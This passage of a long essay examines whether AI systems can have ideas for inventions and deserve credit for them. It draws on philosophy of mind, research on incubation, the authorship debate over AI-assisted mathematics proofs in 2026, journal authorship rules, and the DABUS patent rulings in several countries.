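4. So AI systems have no ideas for inventions.

Hardly anybody disputes premise 1, and nobody has settled premise 3. Most of the philosophical argument is about premise 2.

Searle defended a version of the view that thought requires consciousness in the 1990s. He held that every thought presents its object in a particular way, which he called its aspectual shape. For example, somebody can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man. Searle argued that only consciousness, and no facts about neurons or behaviour, can fix the way a thought presents its object. He concluded that an unconscious thought has content only because it can give rise to a conscious one, and he called this the connection principle.

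The point about aspectual shape fits patent law well. In the AZT case, giving a patient the drug and raising the patient's T-cell count counted as two ideas, though they were apparently the same treatment. But a functionalist can explain the difference without appealing to consciousness, because scientists with the second idea would predict a rise in T-cells and might design a trial around it. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also objected that Searle never explained "could become conscious" in a way that makes his principle both plausible and strong enough to matter.

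Terence Horgan and John Tienson started from experience instead. Somebody who sees a red pen sees the red as the colour of an object at a certain place, so the experience is already about something. They argued that thinking has a feel too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" has two meanings, and thinking one feels different from thinking the other, although the words sound the same. They then imagined two creatures whose experiences match throughout their lives. The two would share much of what they perceive, so they would share beliefs about it, and therefore many other beliefs.

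If this works, experience alone can supply a great deal of content. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't follow that all content comes from experience, which is premise 2. A machine might get content from another source.

Angela Mendelovici holds that all genuine content is experience. She also thinks that the experience of thinking contains less than we would ordinarily say we are thinking. An engineer who thinks about her bottle may have a vague image and a few words in mind, but not every feature in nine patent claims. Mendelovici counts the rest as derived representation, which she does not consider genuine content. A court that required genuine content would find very few human inventors. If derived representation is enough for conception, her theory alone doesn't show that a machine can't have it.

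Supporters of these theories also argue that only experience makes thoughts definite, because nothing in the brain's wiring settles whether somebody is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. This may be a deep problem about thought, but it matters little for patents. A factory turns out the same goods whether they are described as bottles or as undetached bottle parts, and an idea is definite enough for patent law if a skilled person can carry it out.

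The blog post *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the whole approach a "nonstarter" because so many mental states with content are unconscious. Supporters of the approach usually answer that unconscious states get their content from conscious ones. In Uriah Kriegel's version, an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter, who is conscious and perfectly rational, would assign to it. This doesn't seem to require the state to belong to a conscious creature, so the drinks company's agent could have an idea about bottles even if it feels nothing. To exclude the agent, premise 2 has to require that the experiences be the thinker's own.

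Patent law's test for conception does not mention felt experience.

### Solutions that arrive during a break

If people sometimes invent things without being aware of it, as two famous stories suggest, a consciousness requirement might exclude them too. Henri Poincaré reported that an important idea about Fuchsian functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its tail.

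Neither story is good evidence. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* cites Ericsson and Simon, who found nothing in Poincaré's account to show unconscious processing. It also cites research that debunks Kekulé's story, which he told after dinner and drinks and later regretted telling. Anecdotes like these also leave out the occasions when no idea came.

Experiments on "incubation", psychologists' term for a break from an unsolved problem, are more useful. Sio and Ormerod's 2009 meta-analysis of 117 studies found that breaks help, especially after longer preparation and on tasks with many possible answers. *Replication Unreliability in Psychology* (Tressoldi, 2012) gives the average effect as 0.29 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.09, which means that the average person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who didn't.

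Tressoldi's main complaint is that the studies are too small. They averaged 31 participants, which gives a typical study only a 21% chance of detecting the effect. A 90% chance would take about 100. Many failures to find the effect are therefore weak evidence against it. A later meta-analysis by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a larger average effect of 0.393 across 52 studies. But *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* reports an experiment in which neither a break nor sleep helped people with either kind of task.

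Even if taking a break helps people solve problems, they may not be working on them unconsciously. *Creativity*, a 2014 review, points out that a break may simply help people relax or forget a bad approach. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, argues for unconscious work, partly from experiments in which participants switch to another task as soon as they see the problem. They have hardly had time to get stuck, so forgetting a bad approach is a less likely explanation. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* goes further and describes a hidden search that is analytic and goal-directed. This evidence makes unconscious problem-solving plausible but doesn't establish it.

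Even if it happens, people in these experiments eventually become aware of the solution. Incubation is therefore evidence against requiring every step of inventing to be conscious, but not against requiring the finished idea to reach consciousness. In a harder case, an engineer draws a complete interlocking bottle while sleepwalking, with notes on how to make it, and a colleague finds the drawing before she wakes up. Many people would still say the bottle was her idea. Searle could agree, because her idea could have become conscious, but anyone who requires actual awareness would have to say she hadn't conceived it yet.

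### Trying to solve a problem

The objection from intention also has a simple form:

1. To conceive an invention, somebody must be trying to solve a problem.
2. Trying requires a goal of one's own.
3. An AI system's goals come from the people who build and use it.
4. So an AI system does not conceive inventions.

The wording of the American test somewhat supports premise 1. In *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors*, Blaszczyk quotes the AZT ruling, which describes a definite idea as "a particular solution to the problem at hand".

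But people also invent things by accident. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, was working on refrigerants when he found that a gas had turned into a slippery white solid, later sold as Teflon. He had been trying to solve a different problem. Under the appreciation cases, an accidental inventor must recognise what he has, but he need not have been looking for it.

Conceiving an idea doesn't require a goal of one's own either. An engineer who finds bottles dull and works on them only because her manager told her to can still be the inventor. She did adopt the goal, perhaps for the salary, and she could have refused. Her choice may affect how much credit she deserves, but not whether she had the idea.

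Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives. The term doesn't presuppose human-like intentions. Such a system can still arrive at smaller goals that nobody gave it, and the inventive part of a design often lies in these goals. For example, the drinks company asked for bottles that hold together, and the agent found that the pits had to be deeper.

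Patent law sometimes requires an inventor to have an idea of what a thing is for, as with the insecticides in *Smith v. Bousquet*. This requirement concerns the content of the idea, not the inventor's motives.

### Blaszczyk's case against artificial inventors

Blaszczyk argues, without a theory of machine minds, that artificial inventors conflict with patent doctrine, theory and philosophy. On doctrine, he argues that conception presupposes an inventor who actually has the idea. Courts don't recognise "constructive" conception, in which the law would treat someone as having had an idea they never had.

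Blaszczyk's theoretical argument is that a patent is a bargain in which society grants an inventor a monopoly in return for disclosure. He argues that machines need no incentive to invent and are not members of the society that makes the bargain. His philosophical argument is about legitimacy. He accepts that the lone genius is largely a myth, but he thinks that modern law justifies property by how it serves human beings, and that patents without human inventors would look like mere business monopolies. He also finds it ironic that Thaler wants DABUS recognized as an inventor while keeping the patents for himself.

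The doctrinal argument is a good reason not to treat a machine's idea as its owner's, but it doesn't show that the machine lacks an idea. For that, Blaszczyk relies on the rule that inventors must be human. The bargain argument is weaker because companies already take the inventor's side of the bargain when they acquire the rights, and the public learns the same thing from a published description of a bottle, whoever thought of the bottle. The legitimacy argument depends on how people would regard patents without human inventors, and Blaszczyk offers no direct evidence about that.

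His strongest point is that "inventor" is a legal category, which lawmakers can define without settling what a mind is. A machine could then have an idea in every sense that interests philosophers and still not be an inventor. This defence of the human-only rule is coherent, but it means dropping the claim that machines fail the test because their minds lack something.

### Which requirements would also exclude people

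Many of the stronger requirements would exclude some human inventors. Some inventors don't know why their inventions work. Plunkett wasn't looking for Teflon, and employed inventors often work on problems someone else chose. If unconscious problem-solving is real, a rule that every step must be conscious would exclude people whose solutions came to them during a break. A rule that the inventor must picture the invention would exclude people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images.

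A defender could avoid that drawback by requiring only that an inventor grasp what the idea is and, where the invention is a use, what it is for. But an agent that explains, tests and corrects its bottle arguably meets both requirements, unless Searle's argument succeeds.

The defender could also require that the idea belong to a being that can become conscious of it. This is the most promising way to exclude machines for what their minds lack, because it rules out every machine that feels nothing without ruling out any ordinary human inventor. But fitting every human inventor is weak support for the requirement, since human inventors also share traits, such as having a liver, that are irrelevant to conceiving ideas. The defender still needs an argument that ideas depend on the thinker's own experience, and Horgan and Tienson's argument does not show this. Patent examiners also currently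 have no way to tell whether a machine is conscious, which they would need to apply the requirement.

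## Having an idea and deserving credit for it

Even if the drinks company's agent did have the idea for the bottle, it wouldn't follow that the agent deserves credit, just as it doesn't follow for the engineer who copied her design from a colleague's notebook. Moral theories of intellectual credit all require something besides having the idea, though they differ on what. Several began as theories of property, so they explain who should own an invention better than they explain who should be admired for it.

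### Labour and will

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own themselves and therefore their labour. He held that someone who mixes their labour with an unowned thing, by picking an apple or ploughing a field, comes to own it, provided that "enough, and as good" remains for others. One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else, which suits Locke's argument, but patents suit it less well because they also stop people who later think of the same invention independently.

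A machine fails Locke's test at the first step because it doesn't own its labour. Locke wrote that the grass his horse has bitten and the turf his servant has cut become his property, just like the ore he has dug himself. An AI system is in the horse's position, whatever ideas it has, so its owner would own the invention. But owning the result of another's work doesn't earn the owner credit for doing it. A follower of Locke could let Thaler own the patents and still agree with Thaler that he didn't invent what they cover.

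The people whose writing trained the system can also claim some of the labour behind its output. In *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Sloman quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of mathematics, who objects that companies use mathematicians' work "without their consent". Locke's argument gives little guidance on how to divide a result among millions of contributors, but it favours people over machines. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026), So Yeon Kim relies on it to defend human-centred authorship in copyright.

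G. W. F. Hegel gave property a different purpose in his *Philosophy of Right* (1820). He thought that a free will has to take an outward form that other people can recognise, and that owning things is the first way it does so. Later writers applied this idea to creative works, which usually reflect more of their maker's personality than a plot of land does.

On this view the originator has to be a person, meaning someone who can adopt a purpose, give it up and recognise the same freedom in others. This requires much more than having an idea for a bottle. The agent dropped glue and magnets when they didn't suit, but it couldn't choose whether to work on bottles. The theory doesn't obviously limit personhood to human beings, so a machine with lasting projects of its own might qualify one day, though a conversation that ends after a few hours is a poor candidate. The theory also fits ordinary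 engineering poorly, since a wall of constant thickness expresses very little about its designer.

### Effort, choice and reward

According to desert theories, people earn credit through what they do, usually through effort, skill or free choice. Joel Feinberg distinguished deserving a prize from being entitled to it. A runner who trips just before the line may deserve to win, but whoever crosses first is entitled to the prize under the rules. The same distinction applies to patents. If two engineers independently think of the same bottle after equally hard work, they deserve equal credit, but normally only the first to file can get the patent.

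Whether a machine with ideas deserves anything depends on which of these grounds one accepts. If skill in producing something valuable is enough, OpenAI's model deserves credit for the Unique Games proof. Effort is more doubtful, because the computing cost OpenAI money but nobody has shown that the work was any burden to the model. As for choice, a model can decline a request, but it does so because of how a company trained it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a similar one threatens people's claims to credit. John Rawls argued that people don't deserve the abilities and upbringing that make their own hard work possible.

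A better reason to doubt that a machine deserves credit is that nothing may matter to it. A person benefits from credit and is hurt by losing it. Felt experience is more plausibly relevant to deserving credit than to conceiving an idea, because it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a system that has no stake in anything.

Incentive theories ignore desert and ask whether a reward produces more inventions. Credit plainly motivates some people. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, most enjoys solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Current models do the same work whether or not their names appear on it. Developers do train them with something called reward, but this is a number used to adjust the network, and nobody needs a patent office to supply it. If somebody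 built an agent that worked only for bylines, the cheapest solution would be to retrain it. (Whether patents encourage people to build inventive machines is a question about the people.)

The Paris Convention, the main international treaty on patents, has given inventors the right to be named in the patent since 1934. This right protects the inventor's reputation, and Thaler says machines have no interest in reputation. But it also keeps the public record accurate, and a record that names the wrong originator is false even if nobody is wronged. The accuracy of the record is probably the best moral argument for mentioning a machine.

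An accurate record can credit a machine with an idea without calling it an inventor or author. Scientific American describes two papers on quantum cryptography that appeared on the same day and proved the same result. Both had human authors, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

### Blame without credit

Even if a machine deserves no credit for its contribution, the credit doesn't automatically go to the person using it. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this problem an "achievement gap" in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021). They argue that an achievement depends on the value of the result, how closely a person's actions produced it, what the person put into it and whether they did so voluntarily. Automation can weaken the person's connection to the result without reducing its value. The achievement gap is the counterpart of the better-known responsibility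 gap, where a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

Nyholm has since applied this to writing. In an interview, *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines* (Miller, 2026), he argues that the more AI does, the weaker the user's claim to be the author. He doesn't think it makes sense to call the AI an author either, so he concludes that some texts will have no author.

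Danaher and Nyholm, with Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, also argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that users can deserve blame for bad output while earning little credit for good output. A manager who types one sentence and receives an excellent bottle design has shown hardly any skill. But if the bottles shatter because she never had the design tested, she is at fault, since negligence requires no skill. The same is true of a manager who forwards a colleague's report unread, though the credit then goes to the colleague, while with AI it may go to nobody.

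*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing beneficial or harmful content with a standard language model, with a model personalised on that person's own earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for beneficial content than users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful content, with a partial exception in China. British participants assigned more blame when the person had used either model than when the person had not used AI.

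So personalisation restored some credit without adding much blame. Participants may have been counting the earlier work that went into training the model, roughly as Locke would. In a later survey of 155 knowledge workers, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025) by Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz, respondents consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. Together the two studies suggest that some credit disappears, although neither tracked how all the credit for a single piece of work was divided. Both also concerned writing, and inventions may be different.

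In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes a stricter rule for his own field. Mathematicians would get no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. They would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility.

Guo's rule may help a hiring committee that wants to know what a human adds, but it doesn't measure what anybody deserves. Alex Lupsasca published a calculation about black holes in June 2025 and thought that only a handful of people in the world could have done it. That August, a new ChatGPT model did it in less than 30 minutes, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports. Under Guo's rule, Lupsasca would presumably keep his credit, because no tool could do the work in June. A physicist who did the same calculation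 by hand in September would get none, despite equal skill and effort.

### Who signed the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have had to settle these questions quickly. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share was 4% in April, and that about 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Part of the rise may be due to authors being more open about their use of AI. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new paper in two fields for a week in September and writing to some of the authors about their duty to report their methods.

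The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He wrote that he set out to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and found the matching setting in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

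His main example involves Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a related theorem. Stepanov's method uses functions that vanish many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. The new proof imitates the repeated vanishing with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge needed to know how long the chain should be, and Claude proposed √X for a sum that runs up to X, which means a thousand operations for a sum over the first million numbers. He wrote that there were tens of such moments.

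If this account is right, Alpöge supplied the direction and Claude supplied many of the decisive specifics. Alpöge still deserves considerable credit under most of these theories, because choosing that direction took unusual skill and he could have chosen another. But the account is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that sells Claude, so giving the model generous credit is good advertising for his employer. On the other hand, he has an obvious reason to keep the credit for helping to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

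People contributed less to some of Anthropic's other results. In August, somebody asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". It failed, but according to Anthropic, it raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude also produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics for it beyond a one-line statement of the goal. They set occasional priorities and offered encouragement, though encouragement gives them little claim to the achievement.

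On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The paper gives a counterexample, which an internal model found and Anthropic's researchers confirmed.

OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, discusses this in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026). When a colleague named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. A physics paper took a third approach and, according to the Morning Star, listed an OpenAI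 employee as an author on behalf of ChatGPT 5.2, rather as Thaler signed a deed for DABUS.

A company's signature makes sense as credit for the labour of the large staff who built the model, and it gives readers somebody to complain to. It is less informative about who had the idea, since perhaps nobody on the staff did. A company also cannot be named as an inventor under patent law. Claude's signature is more informative about who had the idea, if Claude had one, but readers cannot hold Claude accountable.

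Fortnow accepts OpenAI's signature on that paper, but he thinks an outsider who uses a released model needn't add the company as an author, because the model is then a tool. That convention is workable, but it can't be based on where the ideas came from, since the same model might produce the same proof from the same prompt the day before its release and the day after. Computational Complexity also describes a thought experiment in which a student co-author turns out to have been pasting his collaborator's emails into ChatGPT and sending back the answers. Fortnow would remove the student, but he finds it strange to call the result a solo paper. On Nyholm's view, this is strange because part of the paper has no author.

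### Credit for humans only

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) takes a firmer line, reserving credit and responsibility for humans in the mathematical community. It also warns that AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result". The declaration, dated 2 June, is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union and had 4,445 signatories by late November.

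This is close to Locke's argument. It is a good reason to cite the mathematicians whose work a model drew on, but a much weaker reason to credit the person who typed the prompt. The working group also values the tradition that specific authors take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. When a model does most of the work, the labour is spread over generations of mathematicians, and the person who signs may have done very little.

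Michael Harris, who belonged to the working group, calls the rule a political statement and doesn't claim that it follows from the concept of an author. His post *Quick clarification on authorship*, on Silicon Reckoner, replies to mathematicians who had refused to sign because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. His reading of the rule is the most defensible one. A profession can decide to reserve credit for people because students need it to find jobs, whether or not a machine had the idea.

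The worry about students came up again when Caltech undergraduates planned a "Mathathon", in which teams would use AI to attack open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that an open letter warning that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads" quickly attracted several thousand signatures. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship, Anthropic and the organisers parted ways, and the students turned to finding new proofs of old results. The letter's complaint about companies taking credit from people would stand even if the models had no ideas.

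Other mathematicians want credit to matter less. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematics should aim to enlarge public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. That may be right about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't solve the problem of motivation. People like Tsimerman want to be first, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes mathematicians reacting to the change with grief and anger.

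### Answering for the work

Journals usually exclude AI authors without deciding whether machines have ideas. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. Conceiving the work can count as the substantial contribution. Since 2023 the committee has excluded chatbots on the ground that they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. *Non-individual entities as authors in scientific publishing* points out that this reason concerns accountability, not personhood. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position most publishers follow, also bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility.

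Two writers base their accounts of authorship on this idea. Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, holds that scientific authorship is less about writing a paper than about authorising it. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defines an author as the person who can answer for a text. He cites a trial in which 70 clinicians raised their diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% with AI as a second opinion. The AI may have reached some of the correct diagnoses first, but the clinicians remained responsible for the diagnoses.

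In *AI Authorship*, Neil Levy (2024) argues that an AI system needn't be capable of responsibility to be an author. Journal practice gives his position some support, because journals still name an author who died before publication, although that author can no longer correct anything. A defender of the journals' responsibility requirement could reply that such authors accepted responsibility while alive, or that their co-authors now carry it.

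Machines are worse at some parts of answering for a paper than at others. A model can often explain a proof, as Moshkovitz found with Unique Games, and respond to objections. But it can't lose its job or its reputation in the way a person can, and its developer may replace it next month.

Computer-checked proofs change what people are responsible for. Readers can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without taking Alpöge's word for it, because a computer has checked every step. But a proof checker doesn't detect missing citations. Under the Leiden Declaration, human authors are also responsible for citing earlier work completely and accurately, which is a real burden when a model has used an argument without naming its source.

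### No idea, no desert or no accountability

Somebody who leaves a machine off a byline may mean that it had no idea, that it had one but deserves no credit for it, or that it can't answer for the result. In people, having an idea, deserving credit for it and being able to answer for the result often don't occur together. The engineer who copied her colleague's design has the idea and could answer for the bottle, but deserves no credit for thinking of it. A mathematician who dies the day after finishing a proof had the idea and deserves the credit, but can't answer for it. The head of a laboratory may answer for a report that contains none of his ideas.

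Different evidence bears on each reason, so it matters which one people have in mind. Anthropic's experiments on the inner states of its models could show that a model had an idea, but not that it deserves a prize. If a company promised to correct its model's errors, that would help with accountability but wouldn't show whether the model had an idea. The consequences differ too. If Claude had no idea of the chain of √X theta lifts, then Alpöge was probably the first to have it, when he read the suggestion. If Claude had the idea but deserves nothing, an honest paper should still mention where the idea came from.

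The American test for conception concerns only whether someone had the idea, not whether they deserve credit for it. An inventor needn't have worked hard, and a US patent can name somebody who died before the application was filed. An examiner who applied the journals' reason would therefore add a requirement that human inventors don't have to meet.

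## What the courts decided in the DABUS cases

The judges in the main DABUS cases were interpreting patent statutes, which differ from country to country, so rulings with the same result can rest on quite different reasons. Hardly any of the rulings address whether DABUS had an idea, and none uses the journals' reason, that a machine cannot answer for its work. One way to sort them is to ask which would still stand if someone proved that a machine can have ideas, in whatever sense philosophers require, because those rulings decided nothing about machine minds.

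### One word in the American statute

Thaler filed his US applications in July 2019 with DABUS as the sole inventor. The patent office and a district court ruled against him, as did three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Judge Leonard Stark wrote that the case might at first seem to require "an abstract inquiry into the nature of invention", but that "we do not need to ponder these metaphysical matters".

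He didn't need to, because since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. The Act doesn't define "individual", but the US Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about a different statute, that the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found no such indication. The Patent Act uses "himself" and "herself" for an inventor, never "itself". The Dictionary Act, a general law on how to read federal statutes, says the word "person" covers companies "as well as individuals", which suggests that companies are not individuals.

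Thaler replied that another section lets "whoever invents" obtain a patent, and that "whoever" elsewhere in the Act includes companies. Stark answered that those passages concern infringement, and that a company's ability to infringe has no bearing on whether a non-human can invent. Proof that machines have ideas would not affect this reasoning, since a Martian engineer who obviously had ideas would not be an "individual" in this sense either.

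Stark came closest to discussing minds when he considered the declaration that inventors must normally sign, stating that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. He wrote that "we do not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs", but added that "nothing in our record shows that one can", and noted that Thaler had submitted the declaration on DABUS's behalf. That is weak evidence, because the Act excuses inventors who are dead, incapacitated or unavailable from signing, and an unavailable inventor still has beliefs. His description of the record is fair, though, since the case was never about what DABUS believed. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) lists whether AI can form beliefs among the questions the court left unresolved.

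In the leading American decision on machine inventors, Stark quoted the natural-person rule from *University of Utah* but left out the reason for it, that conception is a mental act. The word "conception" appears in his opinion only where he reports Thaler's claim to have contributed nothing to it. He said, correctly, that the earlier reasoning had not depended on companies and states being groups of people. But it had depended on conception being mental, and he neither discussed whether a machine can perform a mental act nor applied the American test for conceiving an invention.

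The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v Vidal* in April 2023, without comment, according to AI Law Wiki. The Federal Circuit had left open whether people can patent what they invent with the help of AI, and the patent office has since issued guidance on this.

### British judges on a machine that "devises"

Every British judge who considered the question agreed that DABUS was not an inventor, but Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the Court of Appeal in 2021, thought Thaler should still win. The 1977 Act requires an applicant to identify the person "whom he believes" to be the inventor. Thaler honestly believed that it was DABUS, and he had explained that he claimed the patent as the machine's owner. According to Kitchin's summary of the dissent, Birss thought this was enough, and that the patent office had no power to treat an application as withdrawn just because an honest answer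 was wrong in law. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported this reasoning when the case reached the Supreme Court.

His two colleagues disagreed. One of them, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, was careful to leave open whether machines can think. "Whether or not thinking machines were capable of devising inventions in 1977", she wrote, Parliament did not have them in mind when it passed the Act, and allowing patents for machine-made inventions would require amending it.

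In December 2023 five Supreme Court justices unanimously upheld the majority's result. Under the Act, only a person can receive a patent, and anyone other than the inventor must derive their right to the patent from the inventor, so Kitchin concluded that the inventor must be a person too. Thaler had relied instead on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf, to argue that he owned what DABUS produced because he owned DABUS. Kitchin replied that the doctrine covers physical things that come from other physical things, whereas DABUS had produced concepts and descriptions.

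Kitchin's statement in the judgment that DABUS was not a person "and it did not devise any relevant invention" makes sense only if devising is by definition something that persons do. The court had accepted for the purposes of the appeal that DABUS created the container and the beacon on its own, and it had no evidence to the contrary. Kitchin had avoided the words "devised" and "invented" when he set out the question, and before answering it he gave "deviser" its ordinary meaning of a person who devises something. On that reading, the second half of his statement adds nothing to the point that DABUS is not a person, and it is no evidence that DABUS lacked an idea.

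### Legal capacity at the European Patent Office

Thaler told the European Patent Office (EPO) in July 2019 that he had acquired the rights as DABUS's employer. Nine days later he filed a correction saying that he was DABUS's successor in title. Both descriptions are flawed because they require DABUS to have been either an employee or a previous holder of the right. The office's Receiving Section refused the applications in January 2020, partly because a machine cannot be an employee or transfer rights.

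The EPO's Legal Board of Appeal dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2021. In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the Board wrote that the case did not concern whether an AI system can develop an invention without human direction, so it did not need to consider submissions from third parties. According to an EPO summary, the Board dismissed the appeal because the European Patent Convention requires an inventor to be a person with legal capacity, meaning someone who can hold rights. As a fallback, Thaler named no inventor and claimed the patent as the owner and creator of DABUS. This also failed, because he still had to show that he had acquired the right to the patent in a way the Convention recognises.

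Legal capacity is a poor guide to who has ideas. Companies have it, although people disagree about whether companies have minds, and some people have been denied it. In 1858 the US Attorney General ruled that nobody could patent a cotton scraper invented by Ned, an enslaved man in Mississippi. Ned could not legally hold a patent, and Oscar Stuart, who enslaved him and wanted the patent, had not invented the scraper. The ruling was not evidence that Ned lacked the idea, and for the same reason the Board's decision is not evidence about whether DABUS can have ideas.

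### Two Australian judgments about minds

In Australia the arguments did touch on minds. The Patents Act there doesn't define "inventor", so in his July 2021 judgment for the Federal Court of Australia, Beach relied partly on grammar. He classed "inventor" as an agent noun, a word for a person or thing that performs an action, like "lawnmower" or "dishwasher". "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and it came to mean the machine that took over that work. Beach reasoned that if a machine invents, it is an inventor.

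This shows that the word "inventor" can include machines, but whether a machine can perform an action depends on the action. A dishwasher only has to get the dishes clean. "Liar" is also an agent noun, but a loudspeaker that broadcasts a false announcement isn't a liar, because lying requires an intention to deceive. If inventing requires an idea, Beach needed to show that DABUS had one or that Australian law doesn't require one.

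He found no requirement in the Act, express or implied, for "an actual mental state or act of an inventor", and he thought such a requirement would be hard to define. He wrote that anyone who defines a mental act as simply something that happens in the human cerebral cortex has "conveniently defined away the problem at hand".

Beach is right to object to defining a mental act by the cortex, because that definition excludes machines before anybody has looked at what they do and leaves out what thinking consists of. But few people who believe that inventing is mental would define a mental act that way. Neither functionalists nor Searle do, and on either view there is a real question about DABUS. Beach's objection therefore rules out one bad definition, but the requirement that inventing involve a mental act could survive.

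A more serious problem with his claim that the law has no such requirement is that the passage comes from his discussion of inventive step. An inventor's thoughts can be irrelevant to inventive step and still matter in deciding who the inventor is. Thaler made a similar leap in the United States from the rule that the manner of inventing doesn't affect patentability. An old Australian case also counts against the claim. In *Dunlop v Cooper* (1908), Chief Justice Griffith said that an applicant is not the inventor if he had not yet "conceived the idea which his words convey to other minds".

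Beach also gave practical reasons. The Act's stated object is to promote innovation, and he thought patents on machine-made inventions would encourage people to build inventive machines and publish the results. He considered whether the programmer, owner, operator or trainer might be the inventor instead, and concluded that in some cases none of them would be. He imagined a robot on Mars that works without asking Earth for instructions. If only humans could be inventors, nobody could patent what it came up with. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that the robot has ideas. Beach wrote that he need not comment on Thaler's assertion that DABUS perceives and thinks like a person, and his ruling didn't depend on whether machines can think.

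Five judges reversed him in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). Their main argument concerned section 15 of the Act, under which a patent may go to:

- a person who is the inventor;
- a person who would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them;
- a person who derives title from the inventor, or from somebody entitled to an assignment;
- the legal representative of any of these people, if they have died.

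Beach had treated these as separate routes, so that Thaler might get a patent by deriving title from DABUS even though DABUS could never hold a patent itself. The five judges held that every route must start with a human inventor. For instance, somebody must make the original assignment, and a thing without a legal identity can't assign anything. Like the British argument, this one is about legal status, so proof that a machine can think would not refute it.

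The judges also reviewed the Australian cases on inventorship. They accepted that none of these cases had dealt with a machine, and that the word "person" in them did not settle the matter. Still, they found it plain that the law on who is entitled to a patent presupposes an invention "arising from the mind of a natural person or persons".

This phrase combines two conditions, that the invention comes from a mind and that the mind is human. Everyone involved in the earlier cases was human, so the judges never had to decide which condition mattered. The Federal Court of Australia found further support in *D'Arcy v Myriad Genetics* (2015), where the High Court of Australia said that an invention must be "something brought about by human action". But that case was about whether an isolated human gene sequence could be an invention. The High Court was contrasting what people make with what they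 find in nature, and had no reason to consider what machines make.

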